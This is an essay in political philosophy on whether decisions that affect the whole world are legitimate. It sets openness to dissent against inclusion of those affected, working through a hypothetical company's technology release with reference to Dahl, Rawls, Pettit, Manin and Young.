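# Openness to dissent, inclusion of those affected, and the legitimacy of decisions that reach the whole world

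## What is political legitimacy, and in what ways can it be inclusive?

Political legitimacy is the moral right of a person or body to make a decision for other people. Philosophers long treated it as a question about states and their laws, but many now also ask it of international agencies, central banks and companies, which make decisions for people who never chose them. Two features of a decision bear on whether its makers had that right. Openness to dissent is how far people can object without penalty, count on a reply, and change the decision. Inclusion of the affected is how many of the people whose interests are at stake have a say, which can range from a hearing to a vote to a veto.

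Suppose a company has built a technology that will change work and security in every country once it is released. Before the release, the managers show the plan to all two thousand employees and ask for objections. The debate lasts six weeks. Nobody loses a promotion for opposing the plan, the managers answer each objection in writing, and two of the objections lead them to delay the release and add a safeguard. The company then releases the technology without having given anyone outside it a say.

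Few employers argue so freely with their own staff. Yet someone abroad whose trade the product wipes out could grant all of that and still ask what gave the company the right to decide. The company could reply that it broke no law, that it owned the product, and that most people may end up better off. These are serious replies, but legality and good results are different from a right to decide, and ownership is at best one possible ground for such a right.

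### The right to decide, and what people confuse with it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. This report usually calls these normative legitimacy and perceived legitimacy. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, people who argue over the World Trade Organization are usually disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what the public believes.

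Social scientists have long studied perceived legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber traced people's faith in a political order to three sources: long tradition, the charisma of rulers, and trust in the legality of the system. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, points out that people who have this faith comply with policies that go against their own interests, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. A government that people had no faith in would either fail to govern or have to run a police state. But believing that an institution has the right to decide does not give it that right. If the company commissioned a worldwide poll and found 80 per cent approval, it would have learned something about perceived legitimacy, but the person who lost a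 trade could still dispute its right to decide.

Some theorists think the line between the two senses is less sharp. David Beetham held that a power relation is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people involved. This requires more than their believing that it is legitimate, but it doesn't require a standard independent of their beliefs.

Legality is easier to separate. A law can authorise a decision that nobody had the moral right to take, and the mere absence of a prohibition shows even less, because legislators may not have foreseen the case. The gap also opens the other way. NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo lacked the approval of the UN Security Council and was illegal for that reason, and some who accepted this still called it legitimate. (They were using the word loosely, for an act with a good moral justification. Whether the decision was NATO's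 to take is a further question.)

The relation between legitimacy and justice is more disputed. John Rawls held that legitimacy demands less than justice, so political institutions can be legitimate but unjust, though just ones are always legitimate. Philip Pettit held that each can exist without the other. In his view, a state is just if the social order it imposes protects its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state that imposes a just order inappropriately is therefore still illegitimate. If Pettit's view were applied to companies, someone could praise everything the technology did for the world and still condemn how companies introduced it.

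Finally, the quality of a decision's result is separate from its legitimacy. *Deux conditions de la légitimité démocratique* (Roussin, 2019) draws on a distinction from the philosopher A. John Simmons: a decision's content can justify it, but its legitimacy comes from being made by the appropriate authority. A neighbour who repaints your front door may choose a colour you come to love, but he still has no authority to make that choice.

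The company's release may not raise a question of legitimacy at all. Rawls and others tie legitimacy to coercion, using the concept to distinguish the rightful use of state force from mere force. A second tradition, whose best-known modern representative is Joseph Raz, ties it to authority, the power to give people binding reasons to act. The company changes the conditions in which outsiders live without threatening them or giving them orders. Anyone who thinks legitimacy concerns only commands and force will therefore say that the outsider's complaint is about something else, perhaps harm or unfairness. The wider definition, a moral right to make decisions for others, lets the complaint count as one about legitimacy without assuming that it is sound.

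### Procedure and result

Theories of political legitimacy differ most over how much a decision-maker's right to decide depends on the procedure and how much on its results.

Instrumentalists about democracy judge it by its outcomes alone. Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, for instance, measure institutions by how closely they approach an ideal of equality among people, and would accept unequal political power if it brought society nearer to that ideal. Other outcome-based arguments support wide participation, and the best known of these rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. At a probability of 0.6 each, three voters reach the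 correct answer by majority about 65 per cent of the time, and 101 voters about 98 per cent. The theorem supports large electorates, but it gives no particular reason to include the people with something at stake, since equally competent strangers would be just as reliable.

Raz also looks partly to results. He argues that one person normally has authority over another if the other will act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following that person's directives. A company that understood its technology far better than anyone else might try to claim authority on that ground. Critics such as David Estlund answer that knowing best is different from having the right to rule. Raz replies that this objection shows only that knowledge is not enough.

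Pure proceduralists hold that a decision is legitimate if it comes from the right process, whatever its content. In Roussin's example, a decision to slash corporation tax and a decision to double it are equally legitimate if an inclusive and egalitarian procedure produced each of them. This view is attractive because people who disagree about tax need a way to settle the matter that does not presuppose an answer. The old objection is that a majority could follow the procedure faithfully and still tyrannise a minority. Roussin prefers a different objection, which she takes from Estlund. If fairness between participants were all that mattered, a procedure would have no reason to respond to anyone's preferences, and a lottery would be enough because it treats everyone alike. Anyone who insists on voting is therefore relying on some further value. Roussin concludes that legitimacy needs both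 a proper procedure and acceptable content, with some priority for procedure when the two conflict.

Political scientists have a parallel vocabulary, developed largely in work on the European Union. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) bases it on Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government by the people and for the people. Binding decisions have input legitimacy when they start from the real preferences of the community they bind, and output legitimacy when they serve its common interest and deal with problems its members could not solve alone. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process that turns demands into policies. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) describes this as governing "with the people". Schmidt concedes that the categories can overlap, since an interest group's lobbying may count as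 input, as throughput, or even as output if its proposal becomes policy.

Schmidt and Wood (2019, *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*) judge throughput by four criteria: accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They define openness as public access to policy-makers, and inclusiveness as policy-makers bringing in a broad and balanced range of groups. These are not quite the same as openness to dissent and inclusion of those affected, which are at issue in the company's case. Access is less than openness to dissent, because a person may reach policy-makers and never get an answer. The European Central Bank, for example, has to explain itself to the European Parliament and listen to its members' concerns, but it need not respond to them, and Parliament cannot impose sanctions. Bringing in a broad range of groups also falls short of including those affected, since many of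 them may belong to none of those groups.

Much of the literature assumes that good results can make up for thin participation, and that strong participation can make up for poor results. Scharpf doubts that either can fully replace the other, at least in national democracies. Schmidt and Wood are firmer about throughput, the quality of the decision-making process. They argue that a good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of input from citizens, although a bad process can discredit both results and input. Jens Steffek, one of their critics, doubts that procedure is what troubles people about the EU in the first place. He points instead to migration and economic stagnation, which procedural adjustments are unlikely to solve.

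More important for the company, input and output both presuppose a community whose preferences and interests count. Scharpf saw this problem in 1990s Europe, where the German central bank set interest rates under a mandate that was legitimate in Germany. Its choices could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised them or would have. Similarly, the company's six weeks of argument were good throughput for two thousand people, but a decision can do well on input, throughput and output among the people who made it and still affect others whom those measures leave out.

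### Who decides, how, and what

Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024) separates three questions about any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what they should decide. This simpler scheme makes it easier to say where the company's process may have fallen short.

Valentini's main illustration is a university hiring an assistant professor. The first question is who should choose. Some academics would want the whole department to discuss the candidates and decide by majority vote. Others would prefer a committee appointed by the head of department, or one that also includes members from other departments and outside experts. Valentini thinks that each arrangement can be reasonable. A department-wide vote gives more people a sense that the appointment is theirs, but it may end in stalemate if the department is large and divided. A small committee is quicker but may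 judge less accurately. The second question is how the selectors should choose, and the answer is by weighing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses as a researcher, teacher and colleague, with some attention to diversity. The third question is what they should decide, and the answer is to hire the best candidate. Even if the right people follow a sound procedure and agree unanimously, they may find a year later that they hired a disappointment. A good hire also does not show that the right people made the choice.

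Inclusion of those affected is an answer to the question of who decides, while openness to dissent mainly concerns how they decide. In the university's case, a committee of three could circulate its shortlist, invite criticism from everyone in the department and change its mind in response. The process would be open, but only three people would decide. Alternatively, the whole department could vote by a show of hands, without discussion, in front of a head whom the junior staff fear. Everyone would have a vote, but hardly anyone could safely object. The American political scientist Robert Dahl used a similar pair of dimensions to compare whole regimes.

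The word "mainly" is needed because Valentini's "who" concerns the power to issue the authoritative decision, and people can have a say without that power. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) lists speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and having a trade union as forms of influence, alongside voting. A person whose objection the committee must answer, and who may change its mind, already has a small share in the decision. The "who" also affects the "how". Owen Parker, another critic whom Schmidt and Wood discuss, observes that what people can say in a forum depends on who can take part in it. Two thousand employees may argue without fear and still never raise an objection that would be obvious to a farmer in another country.

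The company did well on the "how" question, and the answer to "what" depends on how the technology turns out. On "who", the company would probably appeal to another of Valentini's examples, in which a man named Marc is choosing a charity. The choice is Marc's because the money is his, and forcing him to give elsewhere would violate his autonomy. It is much less clear whether owning a technology settles the "who" question in the same way when the technology affects people who own no part of it.

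### The people entitled to take part

Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos. In a national election, the demos is roughly the adult citizens, and the law usually defines it long before anyone votes. The boundary problem is the question of who belongs to the demos. A vote cannot settle this question unless someone has first decided who may vote. If the company had asked its employees to vote on whether to admit outsiders, it would already have treated the employees as the demos. Scharpf also insists that not every collection of people forms a demos in which a majority may rightly overrule a minority.

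Two general answers dominate the debate. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it, and on strict versions only those people should. The all-subjected principle gives the say to those whom a decision coerces, by threatening them with sanctions, or commands, by claiming authority over what they do. (Valentini herself doubts that any general principle can fix the demos.)

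The principles often give the same result inside a state, where the people who must obey a law are usually also the people it affects most. They give different results for the technology release. The two thousand employees were a tiny fraction of the demos if it includes everyone affected. Under the subjection principle, however, outsiders have a claim to a say only if the release also brings them under someone's orders or threats, and a product can ruin a person's trade without doing either.

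## Can a decision be open to dissent and still shut out those it affects?

Some countries have allowed free opposition while excluding most of the people they governed. By the end of the eighteenth century, Britain had a highly developed system of political opposition, but only a tiny fraction of its people could take a full part in it until Parliament widened the suffrage in 1867 and 1884. Dahl (1971), in *Polyarchy*, used this case and others to argue that regimes differ both in how freely people can oppose the government and in how many people can do so.

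### Dahl's two scales

Dahl starts from the idea that a democratic government continually responds to the preferences of its citizens and treats them as political equals. He argues that this requires citizens to be able to form preferences, make them known to each other and to the government, and have the government weigh them equally. In a large society, these opportunities depend on eight institutional guarantees, including freedom of expression, the right to vote, alternative sources of information, and free and fair elections.

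Dahl uses two scales to compare how democratic regimes are. The first is public contestation, the extent to which people may openly oppose the government and compete to replace it. The second is inclusiveness, the proportion of the population with a right to take part in controlling and opposing the government on a more or less equal footing. He needs the second because a regime could offer all the guarantees to a small part of its population, and the first scale alone would not show how many people could take part.

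Dahl names the regimes near the four corners:

| | Little room for opposition | Wide room for opposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people may take part** | Closed hegemony (Russia before 1905) | Competitive oligarchy (Britain around 1800) |
| **Most people may take part** | Inclusive hegemony (the Soviet Union) | Polyarchy (Britain after 1928) |

Russia before the 1905 revolution had no elected national parliament and no legal political parties. The Soviet Union, one of Dahl's examples, let every adult vote but allowed almost no opposition. Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. Dahl reserves the word "democracy" for an ideal that no large country has reached, and calls the real regimes that come closest to it "polyarchies". By his count, about two dozen of the 140 nominally independent countries in 1969 were polyarchies.

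Dahl acknowledges that the scales are not completely independent. The right to vote in free and fair elections belongs to both, because granting it to anyone increases contestation and granting it to more people increases inclusiveness. He also thinks a right to take part loses much of its value without a right to oppose. He writes that opponents have fewer opportunities under a completely repressive government with universal suffrage than under a tolerant one with narrow suffrage. Ranking countries by inclusiveness alone would therefore give odd results.

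### From regimes to a right to decide

Dahl's argument shows that free opposition and wide participation can come apart. It does not show that either is a component of legitimacy. He was classifying regimes and asking what turns hegemonies into polyarchies, and a monarchist could accept the whole classification while insisting that the Tsar had every right to rule. To reach a conclusion about legitimacy, one needs a moral premise, for example that people have a complaint when a decision-maker ignores their objections, and a further complaint when they had no say at all. (Pettit, Rawls and Iris Marion Young have each tried to explain why dissent matters.)

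The argument also has to move from regimes to single decisions. Dahl restricted his analysis to national governments, mainly because he lacked data on anything else, but he thought some of it might apply to firms, trade unions and perhaps international organisations. He observed that in many countries people had more opportunities to take part and object in municipal government than in trade unions, and more in trade unions than in business firms. It is therefore reasonable to apply his scales to a company. But voters who lose an argument with their government can try to replace it at the next election, whereas the two thousand employees who debated their company's release could not vote the managers out. In a single decision, dissenters need a reply and a chance to change the outcome in place of the power to remove those in charge.

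Dahl measures inclusiveness as a share of a country's people, and the largest gap is that the score depends on who counts as one of them. If a government rules ten million people and lets two million vote, its inclusiveness is 20 per cent. If it then declares five million of the others foreigners, the figure rises to 40 per cent, although nobody has gained a vote. South Africa's apartheid government did something similar from 1976, when it began declaring black "homelands" independent and took South African citizenship away from the people it assigned to them.

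Dahl was comparing countries, so he could take each country's population as given. The all-affected principle concerns which population should be counted. When the German central bank was setting interest rates that put people out of work in France, every adult in Germany could vote, so Germany could have scored perfectly for inclusiveness while French workers had no say. Likewise, the company could report that all two thousand of its staff took part, but if the release affects four billion people, that is only one in every two million of those affected.

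### What the statistics can settle

In *Contestation and Inclusiveness, 1950-2000*, Coppedge, Alvarez and Maldonado looked for Dahl's two scales in 13 to 15 common indicators of democracy, covering most of the world's countries. They used principal component analysis, which replaces many indicators with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component captures the most variation between countries, and the second captures as much of the rest as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. In a 2008 article they argued that their first two components, which capture 75 per cent of the variation, measure contestation and inclusiveness. They also analysed each year separately, and their codebook, *Indicators of Contestation and Inclusiveness*, reports that there were usually only two components.

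Later work with better data counts against this picture. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks thousands of experts to rate countries on indicators that its founders designed partly around Dahl's guarantees. *Empirical Dimensions of Electoral Democracy* (Wilson and Boese, 2020) analysed 24 of these indicators and found three dimensions that together explain about 75 per cent of the variance. These are civic freedoms, such as the freedom to organise and publish; vote quality, meaning elections free of fraud, vote buying and violence; and suffrage.

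Suffrage was almost uncorrelated with the other two dimensions, as Dahl would expect, although this is weak evidence because the suffrage dimension rests mainly on one indicator. Contestation split into civic freedoms and vote quality, which had a correlation of about 0.52. Wilson and Boese point to Vietnam, Cuba and Iran, which in 2019 had few civic freedoms but somewhat better vote quality, and to Haiti and Honduras, where civic freedoms were stronger than vote quality.

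Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024), in *The principal components of electoral regimes*, found a similar split in V-Dem data from 1900 to 2021. Two components accounted for almost 80 per cent of the variation, but the second contrasted election quality with civil liberties and had little to do with inclusion. Suffrage appeared mainly in a third component, which accounted for only 4.8 per cent. One likely reason is that suffrage now varies little, as 98.8 per cent of countries had universal suffrage in 2021.

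Openness to dissent includes both the freedom to criticise a decision and the ability to influence it, and people can have one without the other. An employee may be free to criticise a plan that the managers have no intention of changing. Or the managers may hold a carefully counted vote among people too frightened to speak. A single score for openness would hide the difference between these cases.

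In *A Short History of Contestation and Participation*, Boese and Wilson (2022) make the more basic objection that researchers have never agreed on what the two concepts cover, so many different results can seem to confirm Dahl. In the 2008 analysis and a similar later one, for instance, the indicators behind the inclusiveness component included how countries chose their legislatures and executives as well as who could vote. Boese and Wilson suggest either defining the concepts more abstractly, so that inclusion covers more than suffrage, or replacing them with whatever dimensions emerge from the data.

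Neither the original result nor the criticism settles the moral question. The method used in the 2008 analysis guarantees that the two components are uncorrelated within any year, so their independence was not a discovery about politics. The number of components also depends on which indicators researchers include and how much these vary. Suffrage explains little of the difference between countries today because nearly all of them have it, but a person who lost the vote would still lose as much as ever. Even if every country with free opposition also had universal suffrage, a person jailed for a speech and a person turned away from the polls would have different complaints. Data can refute the claim that one always brings the other, and the Soviet Union, which had universal suffrage but no free opposition, is enough to do so.

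### One release, decided in four ways

The company's release can show how these complaints differ in a single decision. In the version described so far, employees debate the plan for six weeks and the managers answer them, but nobody outside the company has a say, so of the four it is the competitive oligarchy.

In another version, the company asks every adult in the world to vote on whether to release the product. Before the vote, it hides its test results, fires two engineers who describe a fault, and removes critical posts from the network where most people read about the product. Seventy per cent vote for release, and the company says no technology has ever had such a mandate.

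It could also do neither, if the chief executive and two directors settled the matter in an afternoon and forbade the staff to discuss it. Or it could do both, by publishing the test results, inviting objections from anywhere, answering them, changing the plan where an objection is sound, and then putting the final plan to a vote of everyone affected.

A bookkeeper abroad whose trade disappears after the release would have a different complaint in each case. If only the employees debated the release, she can complain that she had no say. If there was a world ballot, she can complain that she voted for the product without knowing about the fault, and that the people who could have told her had lost their jobs. In Dahl's terms, the company in the second case let her express a preference but interfered with her forming one. The complaints also call for different remedies, since a longer staff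 debate would not give her a say and a higher turnout would not inform her about the fault.

If the three directors decided alone, she can complain of both exclusion and suppressed dissent. So can the employees, though they at least work for the directors and may have agreed to obey them. If the company allowed dissent and included everyone affected, she may still lose her trade because a majority preferred cheaper bookkeeping. She could then argue that no majority was entitled to take her livelihood, or that people with more at stake should have had more votes. These are serious objections, but they are not about exclusion or suppressed dissent.

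The example does not depend on holding a world ballot, which would hardly be practical. It also leaves open whether the bookkeeper's first complaint is justified. Someone who thinks that being affected gives a person no claim to a say will agree that the company excluded her but deny that this wronged her.

### Does openness to outsiders already include them?

So far the example treats openness and inclusion as if a decision-maker could set each one separately, but whether the process was open depended on who was included. Employees could object in the staff debate and get an answer. The process was closed to the bookkeeper, who could complain to her neighbours but had no company procedure that would register her objection, let alone oblige anyone to reply.

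The company could fix this by accepting objections from anyone in the world, answering them in writing and changing the plan when the objections are good. Hearing outsiders in this way would give them some say in the decision. Openness to outsiders is therefore a partial form of inclusion, and a decision can't be fully open to people who have no say in it.

Openness and inclusion remain distinct even if openness always means openness to somebody. A single list could record how far each person affected by the release can object safely, get a reply and change the decision. Inclusion would depend on how many people can do any of these things, and openness on how far those people can do them. A country's employment rate and average wage can likewise both be calculated from one list of adults' earnings. Someone who starts earning a wage raises the employment rate, but the average wage can be high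 where few people work. The company's list would show a great deal of openness to two thousand people and none to the others.

A hearing also settles only part of the question of inclusion, because a person can be heard without having a vote. Swiss women could speak, publish and campaign for decades without being able to vote in national elections. Only men could vote in the referendums on women's suffrage, which they rejected in 1959 and accepted in 1971, the year *Polyarchy* was published. The women's arguments evidently had some effect on those men. Dahl notes that few people at the time would have denied that Switzerland was highly democratic.

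Other cases are harder to classify because they involve limits on both participation and contestation. *Contestation and participation* (Boese and Wilson, 2023) gives the example of the American South, where until the 1960s and 1970s literacy tests and election-day violence kept many black citizens from voting. This reduced participation, and it also reduced contestation among those who could vote, because it protected the dominant party from voters who might have removed it. Vote buying similarly lowers the weight of the votes that nobody bought and puts candidates who don't pay at a disadvantage. Exclusion can also weaken dissent among insiders, as when no employee thinks of an objection that would be obvious to a farmer abroad.

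An employee could raise the bookkeeper's objection for her, perhaps because his sister keeps books for a living. The managers would then answer the objection, but the bookkeeper would still have no say. She could not correct his account of her situation, press the point if the managers gave a weak reply, or accept a compromise. This is probably the clearest case for distinguishing openness to dissent from inclusion, because the managers hear the objection without hearing the person who has it.

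Openness to dissent and inclusion of those affected may also conflict in practice. Dahl reasoned that a government is more likely to tolerate opposition when it has less to lose by doing so, and that it has more to lose as the conflict deepens. Openness is therefore easiest to maintain in a small group whose members want similar things. Employees whose salaries depend on a product may argue hard about its release date and safeguards without questioning whether to release it at all. If the company let people who stood to lose their trades join the debate, managers would face objections that a delay could not resolve, and they would have more reason to restrict the debate.

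Dahl therefore expected countries to reach polyarchy more safely if a small elite learned to tolerate opposition before the public joined in. One critic, whom Boese and Wilson quote, called his position a thinly veiled apology for elite domination. The criticism seems too strong for a prediction about stability, but a company could easily misuse the prediction. A company has a reason to begin with a narrow group if it plans to consult outsiders once its members have learned to argue among themselves, but by the time of the release that reason has become an excuse for leaving outsiders out.

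### How the two might combine

If openness and inclusion both affect legitimacy, they might do so in at least three ways. Both might be necessary, each might make up for a lack of the other, or one might matter only as a means to the other.

V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, as Wilson and Boese describe it, is a compromise between averaging its components, which lets a strong one make up for a weak one, and multiplying them, which pulls the total down if any component is weak. Suppose a decision scores 0.9 for openness and 0.1 for inclusion. The average is 0.5, which looks moderate, while the product is 0.09. With averaging, the company could score 0.5 without consulting any outsiders. Numbers like these cannot measure anyone's right to decide, but they show how much the score depends on the rule.

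The argument for requiring both openness to dissent and inclusion of those affected is that when the company dealt with one of the bookkeeper's complaints, the other remained. But almost every decision affects somebody who had no say in it. A bakery that changes its opening hours affects commuters, and few people would call the change illegitimate because the baker did not consult them. So anyone who requires both must also say how much of each a decision needs, which presumably depends on what is at stake.

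Openness can more plausibly compensate for exclusion when the people excluded are also the ones who benefit from the openness. In the university department that was hiring a professor, junior staff without a vote might reasonably accept a small committee if it published its reasons and answered every objection they made. They would have less power over the final choice but more chance to influence it beforehand. In the company's case, the openness benefited the employees, not the outsiders who were excluded. Another six weeks of debate among employees would not help the bookkeeper unless it happened to produce a decision that was better for her.

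On the third view, only one component matters in itself, and openness might matter only because it makes inclusion worth having. Dahl's remark that the right to take part loses much of its value without the right to oppose fits this view, but it fits equally well with the view that both are necessary. The two views would differ over a decision that affected only a small group whose members all had a vote and already knew everything relevant. If openness were only a means to an effective vote, it would not matter in that case whether anyone could object aloud.

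Alternatively, inclusion might matter only because it brings in objections that insiders would miss. The company would then have a good reason to consult people abroad, since a bookkeeper knows things about bookkeeping that its engineers do not. But this is a reason to collect information, and a well-chosen sample of a few hundred people might supply nearly all of it. If the employees had already thought of every objection the bookkeeper would make, the company would have no reason to give her a say, however much the release harmed her.

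## What does openness to dissent contribute, and what does it leave out?

For a process to be open to dissent, people must be allowed to object, decision-makers must have a duty to reply, and objections must have some chance of changing the decision. People also need enough information to see what is wrong with the plan. A process can look open even if it only allows people to object.

Suppose the company puts up a web page where anyone can comment on its planned release. The bookkeeper abroad writes that the product will destroy her trade. She is free to object, and nobody threatens her or removes her comment. But the company hasn't shared its test results, so she doesn't know that the product makes mistakes any bookkeeper would notice. She receives an automatic thank-you message. Her comment makes no difference, because the managers have already fixed the release date in contracts with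 distributors and no one has the job of reading the comments before then.

Even where criticism is legal, critics can suffer for it. *Is Government Contestability an Integral Part of the Definition of Democracy?* (2016) describes ruling parties that rarely resort to violence or fraud but use jobs and other resources to reward supporters and disadvantage opponents.

The power to change a decision is harder to define. Philip Pettit distinguishes influence from control, and John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, illustrates the difference with a man who stands in the road waving his arms. Drivers react to him, so he influences the traffic, but he controls it only if they recognise his signals as having authority, as they would a police officer's. The bookkeeper's comment might alarm the managers into bringing the release forward, which would be useless influence.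 But giving every objector a veto would let one person among billions stop anything. It is more reasonable to demand that someone other than the managers judge her objection and have the power to make them act on it if it is sound.

### Why dissent might help to confer a right to decide

The French political theorist Bernard Manin made an influential argument, published in English in 1987, that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will, or "deliberation itself" (quoted in Saward 2000, *Less than meets the eye*). Rousseau had tied legitimacy to a general will that exists before citizens debate. Manin objected that people seldom arrive with a settled will. They know only some of the facts, want things that conflict, and work out what they prefer as they hear the arguments. In his view, a legitimate law results from the deliberation of all, even if it is not what everyone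 wants.

This argument requires dissent, because people can't weigh both sides if they hear only one. It doesn't require agreement. Niesen (2025), in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin*, a review of Manin's collected essays, explains that debate gives each person the material to convince himself, after which the group can vote. In 1987 Manin thought this also justified majority rule, since the larger vote reflected the stronger set of arguments. By the end of his career he held that whether to use majority rule depends on what people want the deliberation to do.

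In *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, Manin (2017) argues that free speech and a diverse group are not enough to bring opposing arguments into contact. A plan may go uncriticised even when everyone is free to criticise it. He wants organisers to arrange for someone to argue against it, much as the Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making a person a saint. He expects this to improve decisions, make the choices easier to understand and counteract the fragmentation of public debate. He also thinks it treats the minority with respect, because the majority has to hear its reasons even if nobody changes sides. The company's six weeks of debate would fail by this standard if nobody argued that the product should not be released at all.

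But neither the devil's advocate making that case nor anyone listening needs to be among the people who stand to lose. Manin took his model from ancient Athens, where orators argued before citizens who judged the speeches and voted. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote. "The deliberation of all" can therefore mean the deliberation of all citizens, and an account of how people form their will does not establish who should be a citizen.

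Saward objects to treating deliberation as the source of legitimacy. He asks whether a decision could be democratically legitimate without fair voting and universal suffrage. If deliberative theorists say no, they concede that much of the legitimacy comes from voting. If they say yes, it is doubtful that their theory is democratic. They could reply that voting is the baseline and deliberation improves on it, which Saward thinks sounds reasonable, though he had not seen any of them argue it. This reply would suit Manin fairly well, since his debates end in a vote, but it gives up the stronger claim that deliberation is the source of legitimacy. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, who defends deliberative democracy, also accepts that "deliberative" and "democratic" are different properties and that commitments to them may conflict.

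*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit 2004) starts from freedom. Pettit calls a choice undominated if nobody can interfere in it on an arbitrary or discretionary basis. A slave with a kind master may go years without interference but is still dominated, because the master could step in at any time. Governments constantly interfere with people through measures such as taxes and criminal law, and Pettit asks how they can do so without dominating anyone. He answers that the people must control the government, which requires both elections and effective ways to contest what it does. He therefore describes democracy as having two dimensions.

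Elections alone are not enough because a majority can overlook a danger that falls mainly on a few people. Everyone has an interest in not being harassed, for instance, but if only a small group suffers harassment, that group may never win a vote on it. Someone who takes the case to a court or an ombudsman does not have to persuade a majority. This is probably the best argument for counting openness to dissent as a separate component of legitimacy, since even a fair vote with universal suffrage can leave such a wrong in place.

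Pettit does not think contestation is enough either. In a keynote lecture, Pettit (2024) lists it as one of three kinds of popular control, alongside constitutional rules that constrain government from within and procedures for selecting those who hold office. It also protects only the people who can use it, so an independent judge who heard only the company's employees would do nothing for the bookkeeper. (Whether the company dominates her at all is uncertain, since ordinary competition can ruin a business without anyone interfering in its owner's choices.)

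### Rawls's consultation hierarchy

Rawls imagined a society that is a useful test of how far openness can go on its own. Its officials have a strong duty to answer dissent, but its citizens do not have equal political power. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asks which non-liberal societies liberal ones should accept as equals, and one of his candidates has a "decent consultation hierarchy". Everyone belongs to a group, such as an association or a corporation, and a body in the hierarchy represents each group. Members can express dissent at some point in the process, often when the group selects its representatives. The government must take the dissent seriously and give a "conscientious reply". Officials cannot refuse to listen on the ground that the dissenters are incompetent. Dissenters who are still dissatisfied can protest again if they explain why, and should then get a fuller reply.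 But there is no rule of one citizen, one vote, and the rulers make the final decision.

Rawls's example is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan. People can practise other religions there without fear, but only Muslims can hold the highest offices. The rulers consult each group through a body that includes some of the group's members. They must weigh what each body tells them, and consultation can affect the outcome. Rawls supposes that dissent has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women, after judges agreed that the old norms did not fit the country's own idea of the common good.

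Rawls thought that a society like this deserved toleration if it was also peaceful and respected basic human rights. By toleration he meant that liberal peoples should not use sanctions to try to make it liberal, and should treat it as an equal member of international society in good standing. He contrasted such a society with a "benevolent absolutism", which honours most human rights but gives its people no meaningful role in political decisions. He did not consider that kind of regime well ordered, although he thought it had a right to defend itself against invasion. For Rawls, then, consultation makes a large difference to how other countries should treat a society.

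Good standing abroad does not amount to a right to decide for people at home. But Rawls also thought that laws in a decent society impose genuine moral duties on everyone in its territory, and that officials show they sincerely believe those laws are just by being willing to defend them in public. So answering dissenters is part of what separates law from mere force. It does not make the society fully just, nor did Rawls claim that it did.

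The most obvious complaint is that openness to dissent is compatible with inequality. A non-Muslim in Kazanistan could object, get a courteous and careful answer every time, and remain barred from high office all her life. Cosmopolitan critics, who treat individuals rather than peoples as the ultimate concern of justice, deny that liberals should tolerate this. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, reports the philosopher David Reidy's reply that women in England could not vote in parliamentary elections at the end of the nineteenth century, yet few people would say that this entitled other states to coerce England into changing its law. This is a good argument against intervention, but an English suffragist could have accepted it and still denied that Parliament had a right to make laws for her. In response to the more serious charge that Rawls sanctions oppression, *Toleration,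 Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* argues that a state can use its power to curtail difference without being oppressive.

Shang objects that Rawls does too little to protect dissent. Rawls requires officials in a decent society to answer objections, but his list of human rights omits freedom of expression, peaceful assembly and association. A government could therefore reply conscientiously to everyone who used the official procedure while its secret police arrested people who objected elsewhere, perhaps charging them with tax evasion. A few such cases can frighten a whole population into silence, which may look like contentment. Shang would reserve full toleration for societies that protect a right to dissent. Rawls himself noted in a footnote that caliphs often consulted their subjects to obtain a commitment of loyalty or to find out how strong the opposition was.

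Kazanistan's shortcomings differ from the company's. Its duty to answer dissent is stronger than the one many elected governments accept, but it permits dissent only within the country's idea of the common good. Rawls specifies little about access to information, and he leaves the power to change decisions with the rulers. Yet because every group gets a hearing, almost everyone in the country has some say, though many have less than an equal one. The company gave its two thousand employees roughly what Kazanistan gives its whole population.

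### Outside the room, or ignored inside it

People can also be present for a decision and still have no influence on it. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young called this internal exclusion. It happens when other participants ignore people, patronise them or dismiss their way of speaking. External exclusion is the more familiar problem of keeping people out of the discussion altogether.

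Suppose the company invites the bookkeeper to its final meeting. The engineers talk about error rates. She talks about three shopkeepers whose accounts she has kept for twenty years, and says that the last time one of them relied on software, it made a mistake nobody caught. The chair thanks her for sharing her story and moves to the next item. Any count of participants would include her, and she might even have one vote among forty, but nobody has answered her point about the mistake. More seats for bookkeepers would not help much if the chair treated each of them the same way.

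The agenda can have the same effect. Drawing on Young's later work, Cohen and Suzor (2024) warn in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that a company that consults the public may leave contentious matters out of the discussion. A person may get a full reply to her views on a product's menus but never get to ask whether the company should release the product.

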